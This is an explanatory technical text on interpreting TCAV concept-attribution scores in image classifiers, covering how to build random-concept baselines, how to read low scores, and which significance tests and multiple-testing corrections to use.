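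Cases A and C have identical counts, and reversing the CAV would give both a score of 0.90, so only the sizes of their sensitivities distinguish them. In case A, the negative sensitivities are 12 times the noise, and a typical difference in stripes would lower the zebra logit by about 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. In a two-class network where both logits started equal and the other class's logit stayed the same, the probability of zebra would fall from 0.5 to about 0.08. To the extent that the CAV represents stripes, this is a consistent and sizeable negative influence.

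In case C, the negative sensitivities are only 0.3 times the noise. Finding the same sign in 90 photos adds little evidence, because they all share one CAV, and a different random set could turn most of the sensitivities positive together, so the analyst has no basis for calling the influence negative.

More random pictures could clarify the sign of the influence in case C without making the influence important. Because the variance falls in proportion to 1/N, a hundred times as many pictures would reduce the noise from 0.02 to about 0.002. If the sensitivities stayed at −0.006, they would be three times the noise and probably negative. But a typical difference in stripes would still lower the logit by only 0.024, which would take a probability from 0.5 to about 0.494. For most purposes, the analyst could call that influence negative and negligible.

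### Scores that keep the sign and the size

Kim and colleagues noted in the original paper that a different metric could account for the size of the sensitivities. *CEBaB* quotes this remark to justify using raw sensitivities instead of the count. The simplest such metric is the mean sensitivity, which Captum reports as the "magnitude". Captum's code computes an ordinary signed mean, so magnitudes can be negative, as some are in the zebra tutorial. The name suggests a number that can't be negative, and an example in Captum's documentation shows pairs of positive magnitudes that add up to 1, as if they were shares.

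The mean distinguishes all three cases in the table if the analyst also knows the noise level. It can mislead when a few photos respond much more strongly than the rest. If 90 photos have a sensitivity of −0.1 and ten have +2, the score is 0.10 but the mean is +0.11. Both numbers are correct, because stripes slightly lower the output for most photos and greatly raise it for a few.

Positive and negative sensitivities can also cancel when averaged. Network B in the first section had a mean sensitivity of only +0.01, but its mean absolute sensitivity was 0.43. Reporting both prevents readers from mistaking large sensitivities of opposite sign for weak ones.

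Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, proposed a more elaborate signed score. They studied a network that estimates the probability that a patch of lymph node tissue contains a tumour. Their concepts were continuous measurements of cell nuclei, such as area and texture, so they fitted each concept vector by linear regression, which gives the direction in which the measurement increases. Their bidirectional relevance score is

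Br = R² × (μ / σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities across images, and R² measures how well the regression fits the concept. They then divide the scores of all tested concepts by the largest absolute value, so that every score lies between −1 and 1.

Graziani and colleagues' "correlation" concept, a texture measure of how closely the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related, is an example of a low TCAV score with a negative meaning. Its TCAV score over 300 patches was 0.1 and its Br was −1, and they concluded that higher correlation pushes the network towards the non-tumour class. Contrast, another texture measure, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Two measures of nucleus shape with unstable vectors had Br scores near zero, because R² lowers the score of a concept that the regression fits badly.

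The −1 does not necessarily indicate a strong negative influence, because after the division the concept with the largest absolute score always gets 1 or −1, even if every concept in the comparison is weak. The sensitivities also come from a probability, so patches the network is very confident about add little to the mean.

Br also doesn't reflect the overall scale of the sensitivities, although Graziani and colleagues introduced it because TCAV ignores magnitude. Multiplying every sensitivity by the same positive number changes μ and σ by the same factor and leaves Br unchanged. In the table above, μ/σ is about −1.48 for cases A and C and about +0.33 for case B. With equal values of R², Br would therefore be the same for A and C and different for B. Its denominator is the spread across images, which Schnoor and colleagues distinguish from the noise of the CAV.

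When positive and negative effects cancel, μ is close to zero and so is Br. A concept that strongly raises the output for half the images and strongly lowers it for the other half therefore looks the same as one with no influence. If every image has the same sensitivity, as for logits at the layers Aslam and colleagues describe, σ is zero and Br is undefined.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision* (2025) rescales the finite-step score from *Robust Semantic Interpretability* to run from −1 to 1. Its diagrams for two networks, one trained on photographs of places and the other on short videos, show only positive and negative concepts with an absolute score above 0.99. Some of the positive concepts seem irrelevant to their class. One explanation in the paper is that their impact may be low, since the score shows only whether the prediction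 rises or falls, not by how much. The same rescaling would turn a TCAV score of 0.10 into −0.8 for all three cases in the table, including case B, where no photo has a negative sensitivity.

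## Building a random-concept baseline

A negative influence can be consistent and sizeable, as in case A, and still have little to do with stripes. A linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of pictures, so even fifty photos picked at random yield a CAV with a score. Kim and colleagues call this a pitfall of their method. Refitting alone does not expose it, because each refit changes the comparison pictures but keeps the concept set. To judge a score of 0.10 for stripes, the analyst needs the scores of random concepts for the same class and layer. If many of them are also 0.10, the low score is not evidence about stripes.

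### Scoring random concepts

The analyst repeats the original analysis with random pictures in place of the striped ones:

1. Draw many random sets from one pool of pictures, each as large as the concept set.
2. Train a CAV on each of many pairs of random sets, with the same classifier and settings as for stripes.
3. Score every random CAV on the same zebra photos, in the same layer and for the same output (logit or log p).
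4. Plot all the scores as a histogram and mark the score for stripes on it.

The gradients for the zebra photos do not depend on the CAV, so the analyst computes them only once. Each additional random CAV then requires only fitting a classifier and computing some dot products.

Published analyses differ in how many CAVs they train. Kim and colleagues typically run 500 fits per concept, *Explaining Explainability* uses 30, and Martin's 2019 master's thesis on the reliability of TCAV, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, uses 10 for each random baseline. Random sets can also be paired with each other, as in *Explaining Explainability*, so that 30 sets give 435 pairs. But pairs that share a set are not independent. With difference-of-means CAVs, the vector from set A to set C is the sum of the vectors from A to B and from B to C, so 435 scores from 30 sets provide much less information than 435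 scores from pairs that share no sets.

The histogram matters because random-concept scores with a mean of 0.5 could all lie near 0.5, or half could be 0 and half 1. A concept score of 0 would be unusual in the first case but common in the second.

The baseline must also use the same counting rule as the concept score. Martin proposes counting only sensitivities above a threshold. He computes 3,000 sensitivities from 20 random CAVs and 150 zebra photos and sets the threshold at their mean plus two standard deviations, aiming for meaningless CAVs to score below 0.1. This rule moves the neutral value from about 0.5 to nearly 0, so a low thresholded score no longer indicates a negative influence.

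### Where the baseline is centred

Take two random sets, A and B, of equal size and from the same pool. Training the CAV towards A gives a vector v, and training it towards B gives −v. Chance alone decides which set serves as the concept, so the two vectors are equally likely. By the label-swap identity, their scores add up to 1 − z, where z is the share of photos with zero sensitivity. This holds for every pair, so

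mean of the baseline = (1 − z) / 2

If z differs between random CAVs, its average takes its place. The mean is 0.5 only when no sensitivity is zero.

When many photos have zero sensitivity, a low score can indicate positive influence. In case B, stripes had a positive sensitivity for 10 zebra photos and a sensitivity of exactly zero for the other 90. If those 90 photos have a gradient of zero, they have zero sensitivity to every CAV. Random concepts then average 0.05, and the 0.10 for stripes is the highest possible score, because stripes raise the output for every photo with a nonzero gradient. An analyst who compared 0.10 with 0.5 would wrongly conclude that stripes lower the output.

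Swapping the sets exactly reverses the vector if the CAV is a difference of means or comes from a deterministic classifier. Martin points out that the original TCAV software trains its classifier by stochastic gradient descent, whose result depends on a random seed. Swapping the sets reverses such CAVs only on average, which is enough for the formula.

Sets of unequal size can bias the baseline. Suppose 1% of the pool are zebra photos with a zebra logit of 1, all other pictures have a logit of 0, and the analyst works in the last layer before the logits. In that layer, the sensitivity along a difference of means equals the difference between the two sets' mean zebra logits, so it is positive when the concept side has the larger share of zebra photos. A set of 50 contains no zebra photo about 60% of the time, while a set of 500 almost always contains a few. With 50 pictures on the concept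 side and 500 on the other, the baseline mean drops to about 0.39. The original software avoids this by cutting all sets to the size of the smallest.

Martin also added random photos to a training set of 34 striped pictures and scored the resulting CAVs on zebras. As he added more random photos, the scores generally fell towards the baseline mean of 0.51. If a concept has a negative influence, its score should instead rise towards the baseline as random photos dilute the concept set.

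### When the pictures come from different pools

The symmetry also fails when the concept pictures and the comparison pictures come from different sources. Martin took his striped, dotted and banded pictures from a texture database, where the texture typically fills the whole frame, and compared them with random photos from ImageNet. A CAV for dots may therefore encode "close-up of a surface" as well as dots.

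His scores for zebra give some reason to suspect this. He tested five layers of the image classifier Inception v3, from mixed4 to mixed10. Dots averaged 0.90 and stripes 1.00 in mixed10, but 0.16 and 0.51 in mixed9. Comparing ImageNet photos with other ImageNet photos cannot show how much of these scores comes from the source of the pictures. To measure that, the analyst has to build random concepts from a mixture of textures and compare them with ImageNet photos. If such mixtures also score about 0.16 in mixed9, the low score for dots reflects textures in general. This baseline need not centre on 0.5, and its distance from 0.5 measures the effect of the source.

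Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, raise a similar objection to ACE, a method that finds concepts by cutting a class's images into segments and grouping similar ones. ACE pads each segment, enlarges it to full image size and compares it with whole random images, so the resulting CAV may encode the padding and enlargement. SPACE instead tiles each square patch to fill the image, and does the same with the random images.

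SPACE and ACE gave very different scores on photos of intact and cracked concrete. In the example runs with SPACE, the only concepts found showed cracks and scored 1.0 for the class "cracked". In the ACE runs, more than 48% of the concepts scored 0.0, and most of those that showed cracks scored close to 0. Posada-Moreno and colleagues attribute the low scores to ACE's segmentation, padding and resizing. That is plausible, since cracks define the class, but SPACE also selects and groups its patches differently, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. A better test would be a matched baseline that uses random segments, padded and enlarged as in ACE, against whole images. If the random segments also score near 0, the image processing is enough to explain the low scores.

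### How far random scores spread

The mean doesn't fully describe the baseline, because single random CAVs can score far from it. The extreme case is a layer after which the network is linear. The gradient is then the same for every photo, so any one CAV scores either 0 or 1. A random CAV computed as a difference of means scores 1 if its concept set happens to have even a slightly higher mean zebra logit than the other set, and 0 otherwise. Across random CAVs, the scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

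In such a layer, a random concept has a 50% chance of scoring 0, so *Explaining Explainability* omits these layers. Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested the dense layer before the softmax. They expect random patches to score 0.5 because, they say, the concept helps the prediction for half of the images and hurts it for the other half. If no non-linear step follows that layer, a single CAV cannot behave this way, because it raises the logit for all images or for none, and 0.5 is only the average score over many CAVs.

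In earlier layers, the gradient differs from photo to photo. Consider two photos whose gradients form an angle θ, and a direction chosen with equal probability from all possible directions. The two sensitivities have opposite signs with probability θ/180°, which is never at 0° and half of the time at 90°. Adding up the contributions of all pairs among n photos gives

variance of the baseline = 1/(4n) + (1 − 1/n) × (90° − θ̄)/360°

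where θ̄ is the average angle between the gradients of two photos. The first term is the variance of n independent coin flips, and it shrinks as the analyst adds photos. The second hardly depends on n. If the gradients point in similar directions, a larger sample of zebra photos will not narrow the baseline.

The following values are for 150 photos and assume that every pair of gradients forms the same angle.

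| Angle between gradients | Standard deviation of the scores | Random directions scoring 0.10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.04 | Practically none |
| 80° | 0.17 | Less than 1% |
| 60° | 0.29 | About 10% |
| 45° | 0.35 | About 21% |
| 30° | 0.41 | About 31% |
| 0° | 0.50 | 50% |

Even modest alignment between gradients makes low scores common among random directions. When pairs of zebra photos have gradients 60° apart, one random direction in ten scores 0.10 or lower. A low score from one CAV is therefore strong evidence that a concept is special only if the gradients are close to perpendicular to each other, which the analyst can check by computing the angles or looking at the histogram.

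### Published baselines

*Explaining Explainability* reports that the mean score of its random CAVs is often very close to 0.5. Martin also gives the spread for four classes in Inception v3. Each cell below shows the mean score of ten random CAVs, with the standard deviation in brackets. He trained each CAV on two random sets of 50 images and scored it on 150 images of the class.

| Layer | Zebra | Lion | Cab | Aircraft carrier |
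|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4 | 0.51 (0.068) | 0.55 (0.092) | 0.51 (0.050) | 0.53 (0.082) |
| mixed6 | 0.51 (0.107) | 0.55 (0.101) | 0.54 (0.095) | 0.53 (0.089) |
| mixed8 | 0.57 (0.209) | 0.58 (0.201) | 0.53 (0.157) | 0.62 (0.202) |
| mixed9 | 0.56 (0.322) | 0.48 (0.297) | 0.57 (0.304) | 0.51 (0.334) |
| mixed10 | 0.61 (0.498) | 0.51 (0.418) | 0.60 (0.411) | 0.55 (0.442) |

The means stay near 0.5 in every layer, while the standard deviations grow from less than 0.1 in mixed4 to more than 0.4 in mixed10. Nineteen of the twenty means lie above 0.5, but this may not reflect a systematic shift, because none is more than two standard errors from 0.5 and the errors may be correlated, for instance if Martin used the same random sets for all four classes.

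The growing spread fits the derivation, since only average pooling and a linear layer separate mixed10 from the logits. Ten scores with a mean of 0.61 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.51, so a value of 0.498 means that nearly all of the scores for zebra were close to 0 or 1. They cannot all have been exactly 0 or 1, because ten such scores cannot average 0.61. The scores in between probably arose because Martin adapted the original TensorFlow package, whose loss gradient weights the logits of the other classes differently for each photo. The derivation also fits another of his experiments, in which the score for stripes in mixed10 did not change when he replaced the 150 zebra photos with images of pure noise.

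In Martin's thesis, the banded pictures scored 0 for zebra in mixed9, and he concluded that bands seemed "minimally predictive" of the class. He later notes that random CAVs average about 0.5, so a score of 0.5 seems to mark a meaningless CAV or an unimportant concept. By that standard, an unimportant concept should not typically score 0, which is 1.7 standard deviations below the table's baseline mean for that layer.

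How unusual the score for bands is depends on the shape of the distribution. If random CAVs behaved like evenly chosen directions, a standard deviation of 0.322 would correspond to an average angle of about 53°. About 15% of random CAVs would then score 0.10 or lower, and about 2% would score exactly 0. The score for bands is therefore weak to moderate evidence of a negative influence, and ten random CAVs are too few for a more precise judgment. The texture database could also explain this score, as it could the low score for dots. In mixed4, where the standard deviation is 0.068, a score of 0 would have been far outside the baseline.

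### Three ways to make a concept random

Random CAVs, each trained on a pair of random sets, show which scores a single fit can produce by chance. They match the original analysis in classifier, set sizes, class photos and the variation among ordinary pictures, but random sets lack the coherence of a real concept set. In mixed8, Martin measured the average distance of pictures from the mean of their set and found 75.3 for stripes, 98.8 for grassland and 107.5 for a random set. A concept that stands out from random sets may therefore still resemble other coherent concepts. An analyst can check this by adding unrelated real concepts, such as keyboards or bridges, to the plot.

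Pairs of random sets are also a poor baseline for a score computed over several runs. When the analyst refits the stripes CAV, the striped pictures stay the same and only the comparison set changes. To match this, the analyst can treat one random set as the concept and refit its CAV against new comparison sets. Martin did this with one random set and five comparison sets. He measured only how well the classifiers separated the sets, and found that they learned nothing meaningful.

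The linear case shows why the difference matters for scores. Let R be the fixed random set. With a difference of means, each refit gives a score of 1 if R has a higher mean zebra logit than the new comparison set, and 0 otherwise. Over many refits, the multi-run score approaches R's percentile rank, which is the share of random sets with a lower mean zebra logit. Percentile ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one random concept in ten has a multi-run score of 0.10 or lower, and further refits will not move it towards 0.5.

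In one of Martin's results, for example, pictures of the ocean had an average TCAV score of 0.10 for the class lion in mixed10, over 25 fits with five comparison sets. Ocean pictures may well count against lion, but if mixed10 were exactly linear, about one random concept in ten would score as low.

Larger comparison sets make the scores more stable but the problem worse. With difference-of-means CAVs and 500 comparison images instead of 50, ocean scored 0.00 in every fit, to two decimals. The mean of 500 images barely changes from one comparison set to the next, so almost every refit repeats the concept set's chance deviation from the average. If the set means follow a normal distribution, about a third of random concepts of 50 images would have a multi-run score of 0.10 or lower with 500 comparison images. Kim and colleagues expect a meaningful concept to score consistently across fits,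 but a meaningless one can also do so in a linear layer.

A single random concept gives only one draw from the baseline, however often the analyst refits it. The analyst needs many random concepts, each refitted as many times as the stripes concept and against comparison sets of the same size. The histogram then shows one multi-run score per random concept.

The third option is to draw each component of a vector at random and scale the vector to length 1, which requires no pictures. *Explaining Explainability* generates such directions, with components between −0.5 and 0.5, as a benchmark for a different measurement, whether CAVs from two layers have the same effect. As a baseline for TCAV scores, they take little compute and control for the class, the layer and any zero gradients. The distribution of the components must be symmetric around zero. If the components ran from 0 to 1, every direction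 would raise the activation of every unit, and the scores would no longer have to centre on (1 − z)/2.

Random directions don't reflect how pictures vary within the layer, so a baseline built from them can be too narrow or too wide. Suppose a layer has two units, and random pictures vary ten times as much in the first unit as in the second. Two zebra photos have the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A random direction gives them opposite signs about 70% of the time, but a random CAV does so only about 13% of the time, because it points mostly along the first unit, where both gradients are positive. Random CAVs would therefore score 0 or 1 on this pair far more often than random directions do, and an analyst who relied on random directions would underestimate how often a meaningless CAV scores 0.

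## Testing whether a low score differs from chance

An analyst can use a histogram of random-concept scores to judge by eye whether a score of 0.10 is unusual for a class and layer. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. TCAV scores can vary by chance with the choice of comparison pictures or concept pictures. The usual t-tests account only for the comparison pictures, so they give significant results for many concepts that would not be significant in a test that accounted for both.

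### Two published procedures

Kim and colleagues run a t-test on the TCAV scores from their refits, typically 500 per concept. The test divides the distance between the mean score and 0.5 by the standard error of the mean:

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (SD / √s)

Here s is the number of refits and SD is the standard deviation of their scores. The further t lies from 0, the smaller the p-value. A concept passes if p is below α/m, where α is the accepted rate of false positives and m = 2. With the conventional α of 0.05, the threshold is 0.025. Dividing by m is a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when an analyst runs m tests. The paper does not explain which two hypotheses it counts.

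*Explaining Explainability* tests the scores from its 30 refits per concept against those of random CAVs. It uses Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming that both groups vary equally:

t = (concept mean − random mean) / √(SD_c²/n_c + SD_r²/n_r)

The subscripts c and r stand for the concept and the random CAVs, and n is the number of scores in each group. The paper requires a p-value below 0.01 to limit false discoveries.

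Welch's test is safer than a test against 0.5 when many sensitivities are zero, as in case B, because a score could then be significantly below 0.5 but still above the random-concept baseline.

Descriptions of the TCAV test vary. According to PyTorch Concepts, the original paper compares the concept with CAVs fitted on random labels, but the original paper describes comparing scores from repeated fits with 0.5. The library's scoring function returns only the score, and the test is in an example script. An analyst who reports a low score as significant should therefore say what the test compared it with.

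### How a low score can be significant

Both procedures are two-sided, so a score far below the neutral value counts as much as one far above it. Testing only for high scores would discard every concept with a negative influence along with the irrelevant ones.

In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) describe an interactive tool that averages the scores of 20 CAVs per concept, filters out concepts scoring near 0.5 as meaningless and displays the remaining scores below 0.5 as negative influence. In a demonstration on GoogLeNet, most concepts for the class "tiger cat" had a negative influence, and a pattern of tiger stripes had the lowest score. Huang and colleagues use these results to explain why the network often mistakes tiger cats for tigers.

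Suppose an analyst tests two concepts for the class zebra, refitting the CAV for each one 30 times. The analyst compares their scores with those of 30 independent random CAVs, which have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30. All the numbers are invented.

| | Sea | Bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Difference from the baseline | −0.42 | −0.03 |
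| Standard error of the difference | 0.056 | 0.075 |
| Welch's t | −7.6 | −0.4 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.53 to −0.31 | −0.18 to 0.12 |

For the sea, the p-value is less than one in a million, so the score is significantly low. For bricks, the p-value is about 0.69.

### What a non-significant result means

The result for bricks does not show that bricks have no influence. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.18 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with a long-run mean score for bricks anywhere from 0.32 to 0.62.

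A test this small misses many real differences. If a concept had a true mean of 0.30 and its scores varied as much as those of the random CAVs, Welch's test at the 0.01 threshold would miss the difference about half the time.

*Explaining Explainability* interprets non-significant scores carefully in one experiment and less carefully in another. In the first, a network had to recognise striped triangles on the left of synthetic images. The scores for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from the baseline, and the paper concludes only that it has no evidence of sensitivity. In the second, the paper takes the stripe scores in several layers of an ImageNet classifier to suggest that the classes tiger and leopard are not sensitive to the concept, but a non-significant test cannot support that claim on its own.

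The paper also gives an example in which the significance of the scores changed although the network did not. The researchers tested whether a melanoma classifier responded to irrelevant features of the photographs, such as rulers and dark borders. After they randomly flipped the pictures used to train the CAVs, the CAVs became more accurate and their scores were significant in more layers. Some of the earlier non-significant results may therefore have reflected poor CAVs.

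To support a claim of no consistent influence, the analyst needs an equivalence test. The analyst chooses in advance the largest difference from the baseline that would be too small to matter, say 0.10 in either direction, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of −0.10 or lower and one to rule out +0.10 or higher. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the score is equivalent to the baseline within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.10 and +0.10.

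For bricks, the 90% interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.10, so the analyst cannot rule out a difference of −0.10 or lower. The result is inconclusive because the score is neither significantly different from the baseline nor demonstrably close to it. With 500 scores in each group and the same means and standard deviations, the interval would shrink to about −0.06 to 0.00, and the analyst could claim equivalence.

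Even then, the claim concerns only the balance of signs, so the analyst still has to look at the sizes of the sensitivities.

### How the number of refits drives significance

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of refits, so with enough refits, almost any difference becomes significant. For example, if a concept has a mean score of 0.45 and a baseline has a mean of 0.50, both with a standard deviation of 0.30, enough refits would make the 0.05 difference significant.

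| Scores in each group | Welch's t | p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.65 | 0.52 | −0.21 to 0.11 |
| 500 | −2.6 | 0.009 | −0.09 to −0.01 |

With 500 scores per group, the concept's score differs significantly from the baseline at the 0.01 threshold, but the two are also equivalent within a margin of 0.10. The difference is probably real, but it is small. The analyst should report the difference and its confidence interval along with the p-value.

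A mean TCAV score of 0.10 differs significantly from 0.5 at the 0.025 threshold with as few as seven refits, however widely the individual scores vary. This is because TCAV scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much they can vary around a given mean. With 30 refits, any mean below about 0.30 is significant, and with 500, any mean below about 0.45 is.

Kim and colleagues offer as evidence for their test that it removed the concept "dotted" as spurious, although "dotted" had returned high scores for zebra in one GoogLeNet layer. If they used 500 refits and a threshold of 0.025, the mean score for "dotted" must have been within about 0.05 of 0.5, so the high scores must have come from only some of the refits. The test can remove a concept whose scores vary between high and low in this way, but not a meaningless concept that scores consistently low.

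### Why a meaningless concept can pass

Each refit uses the same concept pictures and changes only the non-concept examples, so the CAVs resemble one another even if the concept pictures are a random assortment. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a CAV is random because both the concept and the non-concept examples are sampled.

Splitting the variance of the baseline scores shows how large the problem is. When a CAV is the difference between the means of two random sets of equal size, each set contributes half of the CAV's random variation. If the zebra gradients are about 60° apart and random pictures vary equally in all directions, the variance of the scores also splits almost evenly. A baseline standard deviation of 0.30 then corresponds to standard deviations of about 0.21 from the choice of concept set and 0.21 from the choice of comparison set (0.21² + 0.21² ≈ 0.30²).

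Averaging over refits removes only the variation due to the comparison sets, so the multi-run score of a meaningless concept is still typically about 0.21 away from 0.5, however many refits the analyst runs. But the t-test against 0.5 uses a standard error of 0.21/√s for s refits, which is 0.039 for 30 refits and 0.009 for 500. Values of t around 5 or even 20 are therefore normal for meaningless concepts.

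If the deviations roughly follow a normal distribution, the shares of meaningless concepts that pass are as follows.

| Test | Scores per group | Intended false-positive rate | Meaningless concepts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against 0.5 | 30 | 2.5% | 67% |
| Against 0.5 | 500 | 2.5% | 92% |
| Welch's, against random CAVs | 30 | 1% | 42% |
| Welch's, against random CAVs | 500 | 1% | 84% |

Welch's test does better because the random CAVs include both sources of variation, which makes its standard error larger. But it still treats 30 refits of one concept set as 30 independent observations, and adding more refits makes this problem worse.

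A significant t-test shows only that the average score for these particular striped pictures, taken over many possible comparison sets, differs from the neutral value. This makes an unlucky draw of comparison pictures an unlikely explanation for the low score. The analyst has not yet shown that other striped pictures would also score low, or that random pictures would not.

If enough striped pictures are available, the analyst can divide them into several sets that share no pictures, compute a multi-run score for each, and run a t-test that treats each set's score as one observation. For example, scores of 0.12, 0.05, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.14 give a t of about −15 when compared with 0.5, with only five observations. The result applies to striped pictures of this kind in general. The comparison pictures must also differ between the sets, or the five scores will not be independent.

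### Ranking the concept among random ones

With only one concept set, the analyst can compare its multi-run score with those of many random concepts. The procedure has three steps:

1. Build a baseline of multi-run scores from, say, 200 random concepts that match the real one in set sizes and number of refits.
2. Count the random concepts whose scores lie at least as far from the baseline mean as the real concept's score. Call this number r.
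3. Compute p = (r + 1) / (R + 1), where R is the number of random concepts.

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real concept as part of its own comparison group, so p is never zero. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses the same formula to compare observed scores with scores from randomly shuffled data.

Suppose grassland has a mean score of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.21 over 30 refits. Welch's t-test against the baseline from the earlier example gives t = −3.9 and a p-value of about 0.0003. But if 46 of the 200 random concepts score at most 0.24 or at least 0.76, the rank test gives p = 47/201, or about 0.23. Nearly a quarter of random concepts score at least as far from 0.5 as grassland does, so its low score is weak evidence of a negative influence.

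The evidence is stronger for the sea concept, which scores 0.08. If 10 random concepts have scores at least as extreme, p = 11/201, or about 0.055. This suggests that the score differs from chance, but it is much weaker evidence than the t-test's one-in-a-million result.

The rank test assumes only that the scores would be exchangeable if the concept set were just another random draw, meaning that each of the 201 scores would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The scores can follow any distribution. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses the same principle to test whether two language models were trained independently. It creates exchangeable copies of one model by transforming its weights, compares the original with the copies, and breaks ties at random. Counting every tied random concept as at least as extreme, as in step 2, is simpler and more conservative.

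Exchangeability fails if the concept pictures and the random concepts come from different sources, so the rank test needs a baseline with matching sources.

An analyst who predicted a negative influence before seeing the data can count only the random concepts that score as low as the tested concept or lower. In the grassland example, if half of the 46 extreme concepts are at the low end, the one-sided p-value is 24/201, or about 0.12. Choosing the one-sided test after seeing a low score would roughly halve the p-value and make the evidence look stronger than it is.

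With 200 random concepts and 30 refits each, the test requires 6,000 CAVs per layer. Difference-of-means CAVs make this practical. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times over logistic regression. The same random concepts can also be reused for every real concept of the same size. SPACE, the concept-extraction method of Posada-Moreno and colleagues, already samples each random concept several times and computes its mean score, the quantity the rank test uses.

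If the network is linear after the tested layer, every single-fit score is 0 or 1. All the scores are then equally far from 0.5, so the rank test always gives a p-value of 1. Scores from multiple runs avoid this exact tie unless all refits agree. The test works with any measure, so the analyst can instead rank the mean sensitivity, computed with CAVs of length 1.

### A published version of the criticism

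*Robust Semantic Interpretability* makes the related objection that the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary, and that those vectors are not normally distributed. The paper proposes a permutation test instead. The test keeps the pictures but randomly reassigns their concept labels, trains a CAV on the shuffled labels and repeats this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real CAV's score.

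To compare the tests, the researchers paired concepts with classes that seemed unrelated to them, colours with aprons and textures with great white sharks. They counted every significant result as a false positive. For both pairs, the original TCAV procedure found a significant influence in every test.

They then tried each test with the original TCAV score and with their own score, which is computed by taking a finite step along the CAV. These were the false-positive rates for textures and sharks before any correction for multiple tests.

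| Test | Original TCAV score | Finite-step score |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

The permutation test lowered the rate of significant results for both scores, which supports the criticism. But with the original score, 60% of the results were significant at the paper's threshold of 0.05, whereas about 5% should have been if textures had no influence on the shark output and the test were valid.

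One possible reason is that textures do influence the shark output. These pairs were chosen because an influence seemed unlikely, and the paper acknowledges that it has no ground truth for them. Shuffling labels also mixes striped, dotted and zigzagged pictures, so the shuffled sets are less coherent than any real texture and may produce less extreme scores. The percentages are also consistent with there being only 15 tests (three textures in five layers), in which case 60% is nine results. The experiment shows that the t-test is much easier to pass than the alternatives, but it doesn't establish the true false-positive rate of any of them.

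The paper's formula also omits the added 1, so a concept that beats all 500 shuffled CAVs gets a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can raise. With the added 1, the p-value would be 1/501, or about 0.002.

### Comparison sets that share pictures

The t-test also assumes that the comparison sets are independent. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a multi-run procedure that ensures this by dividing a collection of random pictures into non-overlapping sets. With 50 pictures per set, 30 refits need 1,500 random pictures and 500 refits need 25,000.

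Reusing a smaller pool requires fewer pictures but makes the refits more alike. Wenkmann and Garreau measure variability in their experiments, and for the image data they sample with replacement from a pool of 1,000 pictures. At their largest set size of 300, about a quarter of the pictures in one set also appear in any other set.

For a measure that depends linearly on the mean of the comparison set, s refits with sets of N pictures from a pool of P carry about as much information as

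s / (1 + (s − 1) × N / P)

independent refits. With 500 refits, 50 pictures per set and a pool of 1,000, that is about 19. For TCAV scores, which count signs, the formula is only a rough guide. A concept with a mean score of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.30 would have a t of −3.7 against 0.5 if all 500 refits were independent, but only about −0.7 if they were worth 19.

Baselines that use all pairs of random sets have a similar problem. Thirty sets give 435 pairs, but at most 15 of those pairs can have no sets in common. Entering all 435 scores into Welch's test therefore overstates the precision of the baseline. The rank test avoids both problems if the analyst draws the comparison sets for real and random concepts in the same way.

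### Testing many layers and concepts

An analyst who tests enough layers and concepts will find a significantly low score by chance. For the class "golf ball", Kim and colleagues chart three textures in nine GoogLeNet layers, from mixed3a to mixed5b, which makes 27 tests. If no texture had any influence and the tests were valid and independent, at least one would be significant at the 0.025 threshold about half the time. A correction with m = 2 is too small for 27 tests. Huang and colleagues extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 classes. If that many concepts were all meaningless, a valid test at the 0.01 threshold would still find about 12 of them significant.

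Bonferroni's correction limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false positive among the tests. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for single neurons that respond to particular concepts, uses it as a conservative choice. Holm's correction limits the same rate but can find more significant results. It compares the smallest of the m p-values with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m and counts the k smallest as significant.

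Suppose the concept "stripes" has p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.60 in five layers. With α = 0.05, one result is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm is a sensible choice for a report that rests on a single low score, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a long list of concepts for further study. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* uses Holm for some comparisons across models and Benjamini–Hochberg for others.

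These corrections can't fix an invalid test. If refits of a meaningless concept give a p-value of one in a million, the result is still significant after multiplying by 27. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, the original TCAV procedure had a false-positive rate of 100% both before and after correction.

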